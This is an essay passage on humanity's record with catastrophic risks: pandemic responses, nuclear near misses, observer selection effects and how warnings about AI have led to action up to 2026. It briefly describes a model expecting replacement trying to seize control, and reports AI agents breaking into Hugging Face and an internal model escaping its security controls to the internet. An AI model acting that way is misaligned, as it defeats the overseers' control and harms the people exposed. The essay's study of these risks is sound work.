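Finally, gradual progress could give people time to agree that there is a serious problem, but in March 2020 many were still comparing COVID-19 to flu. Dismissing the danger seemed more prudent than urging action, which looked like panic, so governments that wanted to act in time had to do so before there was a consensus. She concluded that unless institutions improve, gradual progress might not be much safer than a sudden leap.

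Her reading is a little too pessimistic about whether countries learn from past outbreaks. South Korea handled an outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, badly in 2015, then changed its law so that it could approve tests quickly in an emergency. That is why it had an approved COVID-19 test by 4 February 2020. Countries seem to have learned much more from outbreaks that hurt them than from outbreaks that hurt others.

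Krakovna later added evidence on both sides. Britain delayed restrictions against the Alpha variant in late 2020 because ministers didn't want to cancel Christmas. But governments generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant a year later, which gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least when the warnings are familiar. Speed didn't always help, since Canada and Britain banned some travellers when Omicron was already spreading at home. She also complained that the possibility of a laboratory leak had led to no major new effort to ban gain-of-function research, which was fair at the time but is now out of date.

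Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the comparison was close. He argued that most institutions took about two months to act, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for AI if the warning came years ahead. He added that developers can decline to release a dangerous system, while nobody can prevent every new disease. He also expected the causes of AI problems to change less, whereas the pandemic brought novel difficulties, such as every country needing masks at once. When another reader objected that governments had also failed at simple, well-understood tasks, Shah conceded that this weakened his point about novelty. Krakovna replied that a mask shortage was easy to foresee, and that people can make pandemics rarer through safer laboratories and less contact with wild animals.

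*Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (2020) draws a more hopeful lesson from the same months. Governments were slow, as many people who worried about catastrophe had expected, but the public did more to limit the virus than they had expected. They had thought it would spread almost unchecked, and one forecast from 1 March 2020 was for 190 to 760 million deaths. People stayed at home in huge numbers, often before anyone ordered them to, although advisers to the British government had doubted that the public would obey a strict lockdown. People became careful when cases rose and relaxed when they fell, which kept the number of people each patient infected close to one in much of the world.

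A late reaction may be strong enough to stop some dangers but not others. If people cut their contacts by 70%, a disease that would have spread from each patient to three others spreads to only 0.9 on average, and the epidemic shrinks. If each patient would have infected eight others, the same cut lowers the number only to 2.4, and the epidemic keeps growing. According to the essay, such a reaction would therefore help with AI only if the danger becomes obvious a little before it's too late.

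One reader objected that staying at home protects the person who does it. Fear and self-interest both gave people reason to stay home, so no one had to solve a collective action problem first. This seems to me the most important limit on the hopeful view.

because a company that stopped training a risky AI system would bear the cost itself while its rivals carried on.

*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* predicts that AI will get a middling response, neither a ban nor a collapse, because most crises get one. A reader replied that this is no comfort if the danger will kill everybody unless people handle it well. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, has used the pandemic to argue against relying on warning shots, which are harmful but not catastrophic events that reveal a larger danger.

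All of them are generalising from a single pandemic. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that humanity is competent or incompetent at such problems, and that a competent civilization would mishandle a pandemic like this half the time and an incompetent one 90% of the time. After seeing humanity mishandle this one, she should raise her estimate of the chance of incompetence from 50% to 64% (0.9 / 1.4). That is a modest change, and Krakovna said that the episode had shifted her own view of AI risk only slightly.

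Comparing countries is informative because some two hundred governments faced the same problem. Taiwan and South Korea acted quickly on an uncertain warning, which shows that modern states can do so. Both democracies and autocracies had successes and failures. But the comparison can't show how the world would handle a danger that a single careless country could bring on everyone, because during COVID-19 New Zealand could keep its people safe while other governments failed.

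## Is the absence of nuclear war a sign of competence or of luck?

No country could keep out the effects of a large nuclear war the way New Zealand kept out COVID-19. Nuclear weapons are therefore a better test of how the world handles a danger that a few governments can impose on all the others. Nobody has used one in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Almost everyone wanted this result, but more than once it seems to have depended on a few people making the right decision within minutes.

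### A submarine and a satellite

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet submarines set out for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. On the night of 27 October, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, one of them, B-59, had to surface to recharge its batteries. The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington, reconstructed what happened next from Soviet submariners' recollections. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the submarine, shone searchlights on it and fired past it. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down from the tower. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower and saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking. He called Savitsky back and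 calmed him down, and the order to prepare the torpedo never reached the officer in charge of it.

The evidence for the Arkhipov story is weaker than its fame suggests. In his only public account, from 1997, Arkhipov leaves out his own role and avoids the question of nuclear weapons. He thought the story was part of a plot to defame Soviet officers, so he had a reason to play it down. The men who said that Savitsky called for the torpedo did not see the exchange on the tower, and one of them commanded a different submarine. Another, Vadim Orlov, gave a different version in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi 2002). There, Savitsky loses his temper while the submarine is still under water, then consults Arkhipov and the political officer and decides to surface. Neither version includes the vote described in popular retellings, in which Arkhipov alone refuses to fire.

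The false alarm of 26 September 1983 is better documented. Soviet satellites signaled that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. The officer on duty was Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel who spent most of his time improving the warning system's software, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*. He had about ten minutes to decide and reported a false alarm. Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* gives his reasons: a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, he didn't trust the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing.

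The common claim that Petrov saved the world is probably an overstatement. The warning system sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three more command centres would have assessed it. Soviet forces were also organised to absorb a first strike and retaliate with whatever survived, so their leaders would probably have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching anything. A warning alone could at most have led them to raise their forces' readiness. Still, nobody knows what they would have done if Petrov had confirmed the attack, and Petrov didn't know at the time either.

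The United States had its own false alarm on 9 November 1979, when screens at its command centres showed a massive Soviet attack. A training scenario had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes.

### Reliable by design, or bound to fail?

Sociologists disagree about whether good management can make such systems safe. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. His main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where in 1979 a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested it had closed. The operators then cut off cooling water that the reactor needed. In Perrow's view, the accident happened because the plant's parts could affect one another in ways nobody had foreseen,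 and because trouble spread too fast for anyone to work out what was happening.

A rival group studied organisations that run dangerous operations with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists what these organisations seemed to have in common. Their leaders put safety first, several independent channels carry the same information, and the people closest to a danger have the authority to act. The organisations also train constantly and learn from near misses. The political scientist Scott Sagan summed up the theory as a belief that organisations, "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties".

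Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear forces in his book *The Limits of Safety*. Their safety record appeared excellent, but in formerly classified archives he found close calls unknown to the public. *Limits of safety*, a summary of his research, gives three reasons why such organisations can't become perfectly safe: backup devices often share hidden weaknesses, one failure quickly causes others, and people protect their own interests instead of learning from accidents.

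Part of the problem with backups is that one fault can affect several systems at once. Suppose two warning systems each give a false alarm on one day in a hundred. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same day about once in 10,000 days. But if a shared fault, such as a bad power supply, sets off both on one day in a thousand, both will give false alarms together about eleven times as often as the designers expect. Officers will also take the matching alarms as confirmation of an attack.

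A backup can create a new danger. In the 1960s the United States kept a nuclear-armed bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the base was under attack or had only lost communications. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. Had it hit the base, the United States would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber at once, as it would in a Soviet attack.

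The B-59 episode fits Sagan's point about learning. According to the National Security Archive, the report that the submarine commanders drafted for Moscow that December didn't mention the incident, and they tried to keep it quiet for almost forty years. But governments did learn from some other incidents. The United States stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers on routine alert after the Thule crash, and after 1979 it built a separate site for testing its warning software. Washington and Moscow also set up a direct communications link in 1963, after finding during the Cuban crisis that urgent messages could take hours to arrive.

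Both theories can explain a near miss, because one can point to the failure and the other to the recovery. It helps to ask whether a planned safeguard ended the danger. In 1979 it did, since officers had other sensors to check and knew how to use them. In 1983 Petrov's judgement came first, but further safeguards existed behind him. In 1962, if the Archive's account is right, safety depended on a blocked stairway and a senior officer who happened to be travelling on that submarine. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) takes a position between the two schools. It argues that the lessons from reliable organisations don't carry over well to complex, high-risk systems, but that Perrow is too pessimistic about what engineers can do.

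### What governments did well

Leaders have had reasons to use nuclear weapons and have not done so. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan without using them, although neither opponent could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation from the other superpower may have restrained them, but a widespread feeling that using such weapons is unacceptable may have done so too.

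The weapons have also spread much less than people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up those they had inherited from the Soviet Union. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, nearly all countries without nuclear weapons have promised not to build any, and international inspectors check their nuclear plants.

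Governments have also mostly stopped testing nuclear weapons. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all but underground tests. A 1996 treaty to ban all tests has never taken effect because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States, haven't. Even so, the only confirmed tests from 1999 to 2025 were North Korea's six, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the twentieth century.

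The most impressive figures are those for cuts in arsenals. According to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), the number of warheads in the world fell by 83%, from about 70,300 in 1986 to about 12,200 at the start of 2026. But most of the reduction came in the 1990s, when the Cold War had ended and the weapons had lost much of their purpose. Kristensen and colleagues complain that officials often credit it to more recent agreements. Cuts also do more to limit the damage of a war than to prevent one. The Cuban missile crisis happened when the world had fewer than half as many warheads as in 1986.

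### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. The two largest arsenals now have no binding limits for the first time in over half a century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The treaty had been failing for years. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

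President Putin offered to respect the limits for another year, but President Trump turned him down and said that a new treaty must include China. China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute that tracks weapons and conflict, estimates that China has about 620 warheads. Its arsenal is growing faster than any other country's, but even with 1,000 warheads in 2030 it would have only about a quarter as many as the United States or Russia has in its usable stockpile today. A freeze now would leave China permanently behind, but the United States doesn't want to limit itself while China catches up. Each position is reasonable from that country's point of view, but together they could leave all three countries with more weapons without making them any safer.

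Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Reagan and Gorbachev made the same statement in 1985, and Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* notes that treaties followed in 1987 and 1991. But five nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, and no treaty followed. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the new declaration useful but "woefully insufficient". It calls for the five powers to freeze the size of their forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START.

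Other trends are also worsening. The number of warheads available for use is rising again, and the total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired ones. In May 2026 a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed outcome, the third in a row to do so. More encouragingly, SIPRI found that India and Pakistan both took steps to avoid escalation when they fought briefly in May 2025, even though India struck bases that probably had nuclear roles.

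### Two to one

By 2026 the world had gone 81 years without a nuclear war. If the chance of one is the same every year, the chance of going *n* years without one is (1 − yearly chance)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% |

The record is good evidence against a yearly risk of 5%, because so long a period without nuclear war would be about 28 times as likely at 1%. But it is only weak evidence for 0.1% over 1%, since it is only about twice as likely at the lower rate. Someone who first thought those two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 68%, and would need about 330 years without nuclear war in total to favour it by twenty to one. The difference matters because at 1% a year, a nuclear war in the next century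 is more likely than not.

How strongly near misses support the pessimist's view depends on how likely each was to lead to war. If there have been ten serious ones, each with a 10% chance of leading to war, the world had about a 35% chance of getting through them all without one. If the chance was 1% each time, that figure rises to about 90%. So it matters whether Savitsky's order could have reached the torpedo room, and what Soviet generals would have done with Petrov's report. The risk has also changed over time, and was surely higher in October 1962 than in 1995.

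### Recklessness or a hidden filter

AI safety researchers argue about why there has been no nuclear war because the answer affects how far they trust people with dangerous technology. *How good is humanity at coordination?* (Buck Shlegeris, 2020) presents the dispute as a conversation between Shlegeris and a composite opponent. Shlegeris sees a history of recklessness, including the Soviet "dead hand", a system meant to make retaliation possible even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. His opponent distrusts alarming stories and prefers questions that people could have bet on in 1945, such as how many nuclear weapons countries would fire in anger over the next fifty years. The answer was none, and Shlegeris admits he would have lost that bet.

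He replies that he would have won most of the others. He might have given a 30% chance to no nuclear use, which isn't a bad mistake. But many reckless acts happened that he would have given a 30% chance, and he thinks the optimists would have given them only 5%. If an optimist had been 95% sure there would be no nuclear use, that outcome favours her view over his by about three to one (95/30). Each reckless act favours his view by six to one (30/5), so one such act more than cancels her advantage.

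This scoring has two weaknesses. First, it leaves out the bets Shlegeris would have lost. David Manheim, commenting on the post, listed arms treaties, inspections and countries that gave up their weapons, and thought the contest was much less one-sided. The second weakness is more serious. As the opponent also objects, only the bet on war concerns what people actually care about. Unless reckless behavior by leaders usually leads to war, evidence of it doesn't show that war is likely.

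Rohin Shah, who also took part in the argument about COVID-19, mostly agreed with the opponent. In the comments, he inferred from the lack of very bad failures, by which he meant something like the death of a significant fraction of humanity, that some filter nobody has identified makes them unlikely. He said he would change his mind considerably if COVID-19 turned out to have come from a biosecurity failure, since the filter would then be weaker than he had thought. He applied the idea mainly to accidents, which almost everyone wants to prevent, and not to conflicts, which some people may want. He noted that nothing had prevented the Second World War, which by his figure killed about 2% of humanity.

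The 1983 alarm gives Shah some support. The Soviet Union planned to wait for actual explosions before launching its missiles, which most people who tell the story don't know, and that plan was a filter of the kind he describes. But it is hard to rely on a filter that nobody has identified. This one may have existed only in one country's forces in one decade, and the Soviet Union was already working towards launching its missiles while an attack was still under way. Accident and conflict are also hard to separate when nuclear weapons are involved. Savitsky's mistake would have been an accident, but he could have made it only because two governments had deliberately sent armed ships to confront each other.

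### Evidence that only survivors can see

All these calculations assume that a nuclear war would have left someone to record it. If it had killed everyone, nobody would be here to study it. This bias, which arises because only survivors can examine the evidence, is called an observer selection effect. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* points out that any observers must find that their own species has survived so far, however dangerous their world is.

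*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a toy model to show how this can make people overconfident. Call the chance of a catastrophe *P* and the chance that people survive it *Q*. Among worlds that still have people, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If the chance of a catastrophe (*P*) is 50% and the chance of surviving one (*Q*) is 10%, only about 9% of surviving worlds have had a catastrophe. Historians in the surviving worlds who relied on that frequency would estimate the risk at less than a fifth of its true size.

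It is less clear how people should correct for this. Lukas Finnveden worked through an example in the comments on Shlegeris's post, with numbers he chose for illustration. At first, someone thinks it equally likely that humans are more or less competent with dangerous technology. The outcomes have these chances:

| | If humans are more competent | If humans are less competent |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone survives | 70% | 10% |
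| Only 5% survive | 20% | 20% |
| Everyone dies | 10% | 70% |

She then finds herself in a world where everyone survived. Finnveden compared how much more she should believe in human competence under two theories of self-locating belief, which is belief about who or where you are among all the people you might have been. The theories differ in an example where 100 worlds each start with 100 people.

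Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were chosen at random from the people who exist. If humans are more competent, 7,000 people live in undamaged worlds and 100 in ruined ones, so 98.6% see an undamaged world. If humans are less competent, 1,000 people live in undamaged worlds and 100 in ruined ones, so 90.9% see an undamaged world. Since nearly everyone sees an undamaged world in both cases, seeing one raises her belief that humans are more competent only from 50% to about 52%.

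Under the self-indication assumption, she should also count her own existence as evidence for theories on which more people exist. If humans are more competent, there are seven times as many people in undamaged worlds, so her belief that humans are more competent rises to 87.5%. She would have reached the same figure by ignoring selection effects and comparing 70% with 10%.

Philosophers haven't settled which assumption is right. Finnveden was suspicious of the first because its answer depends on who is counted. If someone thinks of herself as a random pick from everyone who has ever lived, rather than everyone alive this year, the two theories give similar results. The second is awkward too, since it can make someone almost certain that the universe is enormous merely because she exists. *How to Select Observers* (2020) likewise finds that changing the assumptions can completely change these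 effects, and recommends that anyone who relies on them state their assumptions in full.

For nuclear war, though, the choice between the two theories may not matter much. Shah replied in the same discussion that a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave plenty of observers, yet no human-made disaster that large has happened. The epidemics that Europeans carried to the Americas after 1492 may be an exception. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that they killed about a tenth of the world's people, though over a century. We can test Shah's point by changing Finnveden's example so that the only possible disaster is a war that kills one person in ten, with a 30% chance if humans are more competent and a 90% chance if they are less so. The self-sampling assumption then raises belief in competence to 87%, almost exactly what the other theory gives. Even if the war killed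 5 billion of the world's 8 billion people, the assumption would raise that belief to 79%.

Shlegeris accepted that a nuclear war would probably have left survivors, so he couldn't use selection effects to explain away the bet he had lost. Finnveden also cited Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who had said in a podcast that allowing for selection effects changes the estimated risk of nuclear war by less than a factor of two. The theories give different answers only for dangers that would leave almost nobody alive, where humanity's survival so far may be hardly any evidence of competence.

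## Do warnings lead to action, and have they done so for AI?

Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about dangers that would kill everyone, so people have to act on warnings before such a disaster. AI researchers have argued for years about whether people will do that. The argument became less theoretical in 2026, when AI systems caused trouble that companies, governments and voters had to respond to.

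### Waiting for a fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in October 2017 that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence. He began with the smoke-filled room experiment, in which students beside calm companions mostly stayed in their seats. He pointed out that smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than a ringing alarm, since most alarms are false. He thought alarms work because they create common knowledge. Everyone hears the alarm and knows that the others hear it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected no event in AI to do the same, and thought researchers would go on mistaking their fear of embarrassment for honest doubt. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* quoted his warning that anyone who waited for the doubt to clear would "not act until it's too late to help much, in the best case".

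The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a group's response can depend on how willing a few people are to act early. Suppose 100 researchers are privately worried about AI. The first will say so publicly even if nobody else does, the second will speak once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for the other 99. All 100 end up speaking. Now suppose the second researcher also waits for two others. The first speaks, nobody follows, and an outsider sees one worried researcher and 99 who seem calm. A warning that made each researcher willing to speak with one fewer companion would lead all 100 to speak, and so would one more person willing to speak alone.

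Grace puts her hopes in such people, and doubts that even fire alarms free anyone from embarrassment. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with unconcerned actors stayed even though a fire alarm was ringing. In another film, people heard an alarm and waited to be told what to do. Grace suggests that when an alarm does help, it may be because nervous people can point to it instead of defending their own judgement. A friend who says "this is smoke, we have to get out" can help in much the same way. She also argues that if most people believed the world was flat, evidence, discussion and a few brave dissenters could change their minds without any single event that made the truth safe to say.

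Yudkowsky's defenders can answer that alarms are rare because somebody has to pay to install them, which is a reason to build one for AI. They can also point to February 2020, when evidence about COVID-19 accumulated for a month while most governments waited. So the two sides disagree mainly about speed, since concern may build steadily, as Grace expects, and still arrive too late.

Yudkowsky's case also seems to have assumed that the evidence would look much the same until AGI arrived, which now looks wrong. *Preparing for a warning shot* points out that companies keep retraining and replacing their models. A model that expects to be replaced might try to seize control before it could succeed, and people would see it fail.

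### Would a disaster help?

In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2022) doubted that even a disaster would get governments to act on AI. He had advised people who wanted such action to practise on pandemics. He argued that stopping gain-of-function research should have been easy after COVID-19, because governments paid for much of it and, in his telling, the only people who wanted it were half a dozen researchers who thought it was cool and might help. Yet advocates for stopping it had achieved "approximately nothing". He expected AI to be harder, because enormous commercial interests want it and the case for expecting catastrophe is more abstract. He concluded that anyone who expects governments to act after a warning has to explain why advocates will be so much more effective next time.

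The United States has since stopped funding the research it considers most dangerous, six years after the pandemic began. Soares's claim of "nothing" was therefore premature, though a six-year response would be slow for AI.

Several researchers replied to Soares at the time. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, said that a government can fail at one task and still succeed at a harder one, so a single failure isn't overwhelming evidence. He put the chance that governments would act sensibly on AI at perhaps 10%. Another reader recalled Anders Sandberg's finding that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. CFCs fit this rule once substitutes existed. Nuclear weapons are an exception, since many governments have wanted them and few have built them, but both superpowers wanted to stop their spread and could pressure their allies. AI is more profitable than either, which supports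 Soares's argument.

Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, thought he was wrong to focus on governments. They hoped that, whatever governments did, a warning would change the behaviour of AI companies, where some staff already worried about the danger.

In two of the replies, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland gave numbers. Larsen put the chance of a warning shot below 10%. If one came, he thought there was an 80% chance that people would put more effort into safety and slow down, and then a 70% chance that this would be enough. Lifland thought at least one warning shot was 75% likely. He gave a 50% chance that safety advocates would then have a good plan ready, 35% that they could get it carried out, and 5% that it would turn a coming disaster into a good future. Once a warning has come, Larsen's estimates imply a 56% chance that it leads to safety (0.8 × 0.7), and Lifland's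 imply less than 1% (0.5 × 0.35 × 0.05). Both called their numbers rough, and Lifland was considering only worlds that were otherwise heading for disaster. Even so, much of the gap comes from the final step, which is whether the response to a warning would be enough.

### A bill that was already written

Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness, injured more than 10,000 babies before its German maker withdrew it in November 1961. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve it. In July 1962 the *Washington Post* published her story. Less than three months later President Kennedy signed a law that required companies to prove that a new drug works.

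That requirement had little to do with thalidomide. Kelsey had kept the drug out under a 1938 law that already required evidence of safety. But Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, and his bill was close to failing when the story broke. West Germany, where most of the victims lived, had no comparable bill pending and passed a comprehensive drug law only in 1976. The size of the harm evidently didn't determine how fast each country acted.

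The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that policy changes when three things coincide: officials recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal, and the politics are favourable. If each had a 30% chance of being in place in a given year, independently of the others, all three would coincide in about 3% of years. A disaster that made the problem undeniable would raise the chance to 9%. If it also made the politics favourable, the chance would rise to 30%, which is the chance that somebody has a workable proposal.

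Thomas Birkland, who studied how American disasters affect policy, found a similar pattern. After earthquakes, an organised community of scientists and engineers was ready to press Congress for safer buildings. No such community existed for hurricanes, and discussion after them was mostly about relief. Earlier work on a law also helped after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the 1970s, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act seventeen months after the accident. According to AI Impacts, a research group, the act phased in double hulls for tankers and banned some tankers from the bay where the spill happened.

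*Warning shots for AI existential risk* adds two conditions for a warning to restrain AI. People have to believe that AI caused the harm, and they have to turn against further development instead of wanting more of it. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Americans took it as a warning and responded within a year by founding NASA and spending more on rockets. A frightening display of another country's AI might similarly make people want more AI development.

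The Option Space, a newsletter, cites the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 as a warning that produced binding treaties within months. It did, but those treaties only oblige governments to report nuclear accidents and help one another afterwards. A treaty on the safety of the reactors took until 1994 and has no penalties.

### Acting before anyone was hurt

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague warned him that the bacteria might escape, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten others publicly asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. About 140 people met the next February at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume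 most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments judged riskier. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar precautions a condition of its grants. It relaxed them a few years later, after the work had continued without accidents.

Asilomar is good evidence for Grace's view, since nobody had been hurt and there was no alarm. A few scientists risked looking timid, and the rest listened. But the circumstances were unusually favorable. The field was small, one agency funded much of it, and the biotechnology industry barely existed, so a pause delayed careers by a few months and cost investors almost nothing. The Soviet Union sent scientists to the meeting while it was secretly starting to apply the new techniques to weapons. No one can tell how much harm the precautions prevented, because the experiments may have been safe anyway.

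People acted on a much larger scale against the year 2000 computer bug. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many systems would read 2000 as 1900. Specialists had warned about this for decades, and a 1993 *Computerworld* article by Peter de Jager brought the problem to managers' attention. In 1998 Congress passed a law that protected companies from some lawsuits if they shared what they knew about the bug. The consultancy Gartner estimated that repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. When the date came, little went wrong, though a hospital computer in Sheffield had given more than 150 pregnant women wrong results for Down's syndrome tests.

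The economist John Quiggin argued that much of the money spent on fixing the Y2K bug was wasted, because countries and organisations that did little also had few problems. Some of them probably benefited from others' work, since they ran software that its American makers had already fixed. Even if the world overspent, it responded to a technical warning about something that had never happened.

The Y2K bug gave managers far better incentives to act than AI does. They knew the exact date and could test a system by setting its clock forward. Nobody gained an advantage over a rival by leaving the bug in, and a bank that ignored it would have wrecked its own accounts, so it had no reason to wait for others to pay.

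### From letters to laws

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful AI systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company paused. In May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of leading developers OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the statement may have done more than any other document to make public worry about AI respectable.

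Governments responded quickly, though mostly with promises. In July 2023, seven companies told the White House that they would test their systems before release. In October, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. In November, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park, in England, and declared that AI could cause catastrophic harm, but accepted no obligations. Biden's order was binding, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

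Binding laws took longer, and Business Standard describes the three main ones. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, test whether their systems can be made to misbehave, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. None of the three limits how fast models may improve. California's governor signed SB 53 in 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill.

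Employees at AI companies got part of what they asked for. In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in a public letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing safety concerns. They asked companies to let staff warn the public without retaliation. California's SB 53, signed almost sixteen months later, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities.

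Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has weakened an important promise. In September 2023 it pledged to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and would no longer commit to pausing if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change was predictable, because a company that pauses alone may let a less careful competitor take the lead. It also shows that a voluntary pledge guarantees little when keeping it would hurt the company.

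### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, a group of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents and realized about a week later that they were responsible. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, says that OpenAI effectively lost control of its technology. Five weeks after the attack, the company announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its newest models.

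Alarm spread fastest in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and on 12 September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day. They behaved much like Granovetter's researchers, who hold back until someone else speaks first. Martin also attributes the alarm to reports that people had tried to use Claude for research that could aid biological weapons, and to the growing number of people who had seen for themselves what AI could do.

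But agreeing is easier than acting. Martin describes OpenAI and Anthropic as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

OpenAI slowed down again after 20 September, when one of its internal models got past its security controls and reached the internet without permission. Within days, the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within authorized limits in internal tests.

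Governments have talked a great deal about the risks of AI. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, for the Future of Life Institute, describes one week at the United Nations. Twenty-two countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Security Council, but President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Later that week the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a continuing dialogue on the subject. The channel will be less useful if neither country knows when to use it, and Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, had found in April that no working criteria existed for deciding when an incident should go beyond national authorities.

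On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised stronger internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

Times in the table run from the extinction statement of May 2023 for the first five responses and from the Hugging Face attack for the rest, unless the table lists another starting point.

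| Response | Time until it took effect or became public | Force | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven companies' promises to the White House | 7 weeks | Voluntary | Each company |
| Biden's reporting order | 5 months | Binding | The president, who did |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 26 months | Binding | EU lawmakers |
| California's SB 53 | 31 months | Binding | The state, or Congress by overriding it |
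| New York's RAISE Act | 43 months, in January 2027 | Binding | The state, or Congress by overriding it |
| OpenAI's first training pause | 5 weeks | Voluntary | Over after two weeks |
| OpenAI's wider pause | Days after the September incident | Voluntary | OpenAI |
| US–China incident channel | 11 weeks | Political promise | Either government |
| White House accord | 11 weeks | Voluntary | Each signatory |
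| Anthropic's training delay | 15 weeks | Voluntary | Anthropic |

Nearly all the quick responses were voluntary, while binding ones took years. Biden's order was the exception because a president could issue it alone, which also meant his successor could cancel it. The dates don't prove that the warnings caused the responses. The EU had proposed its law in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Anthropic says no security incident prompted its delay.

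### What voters wanted and what they got

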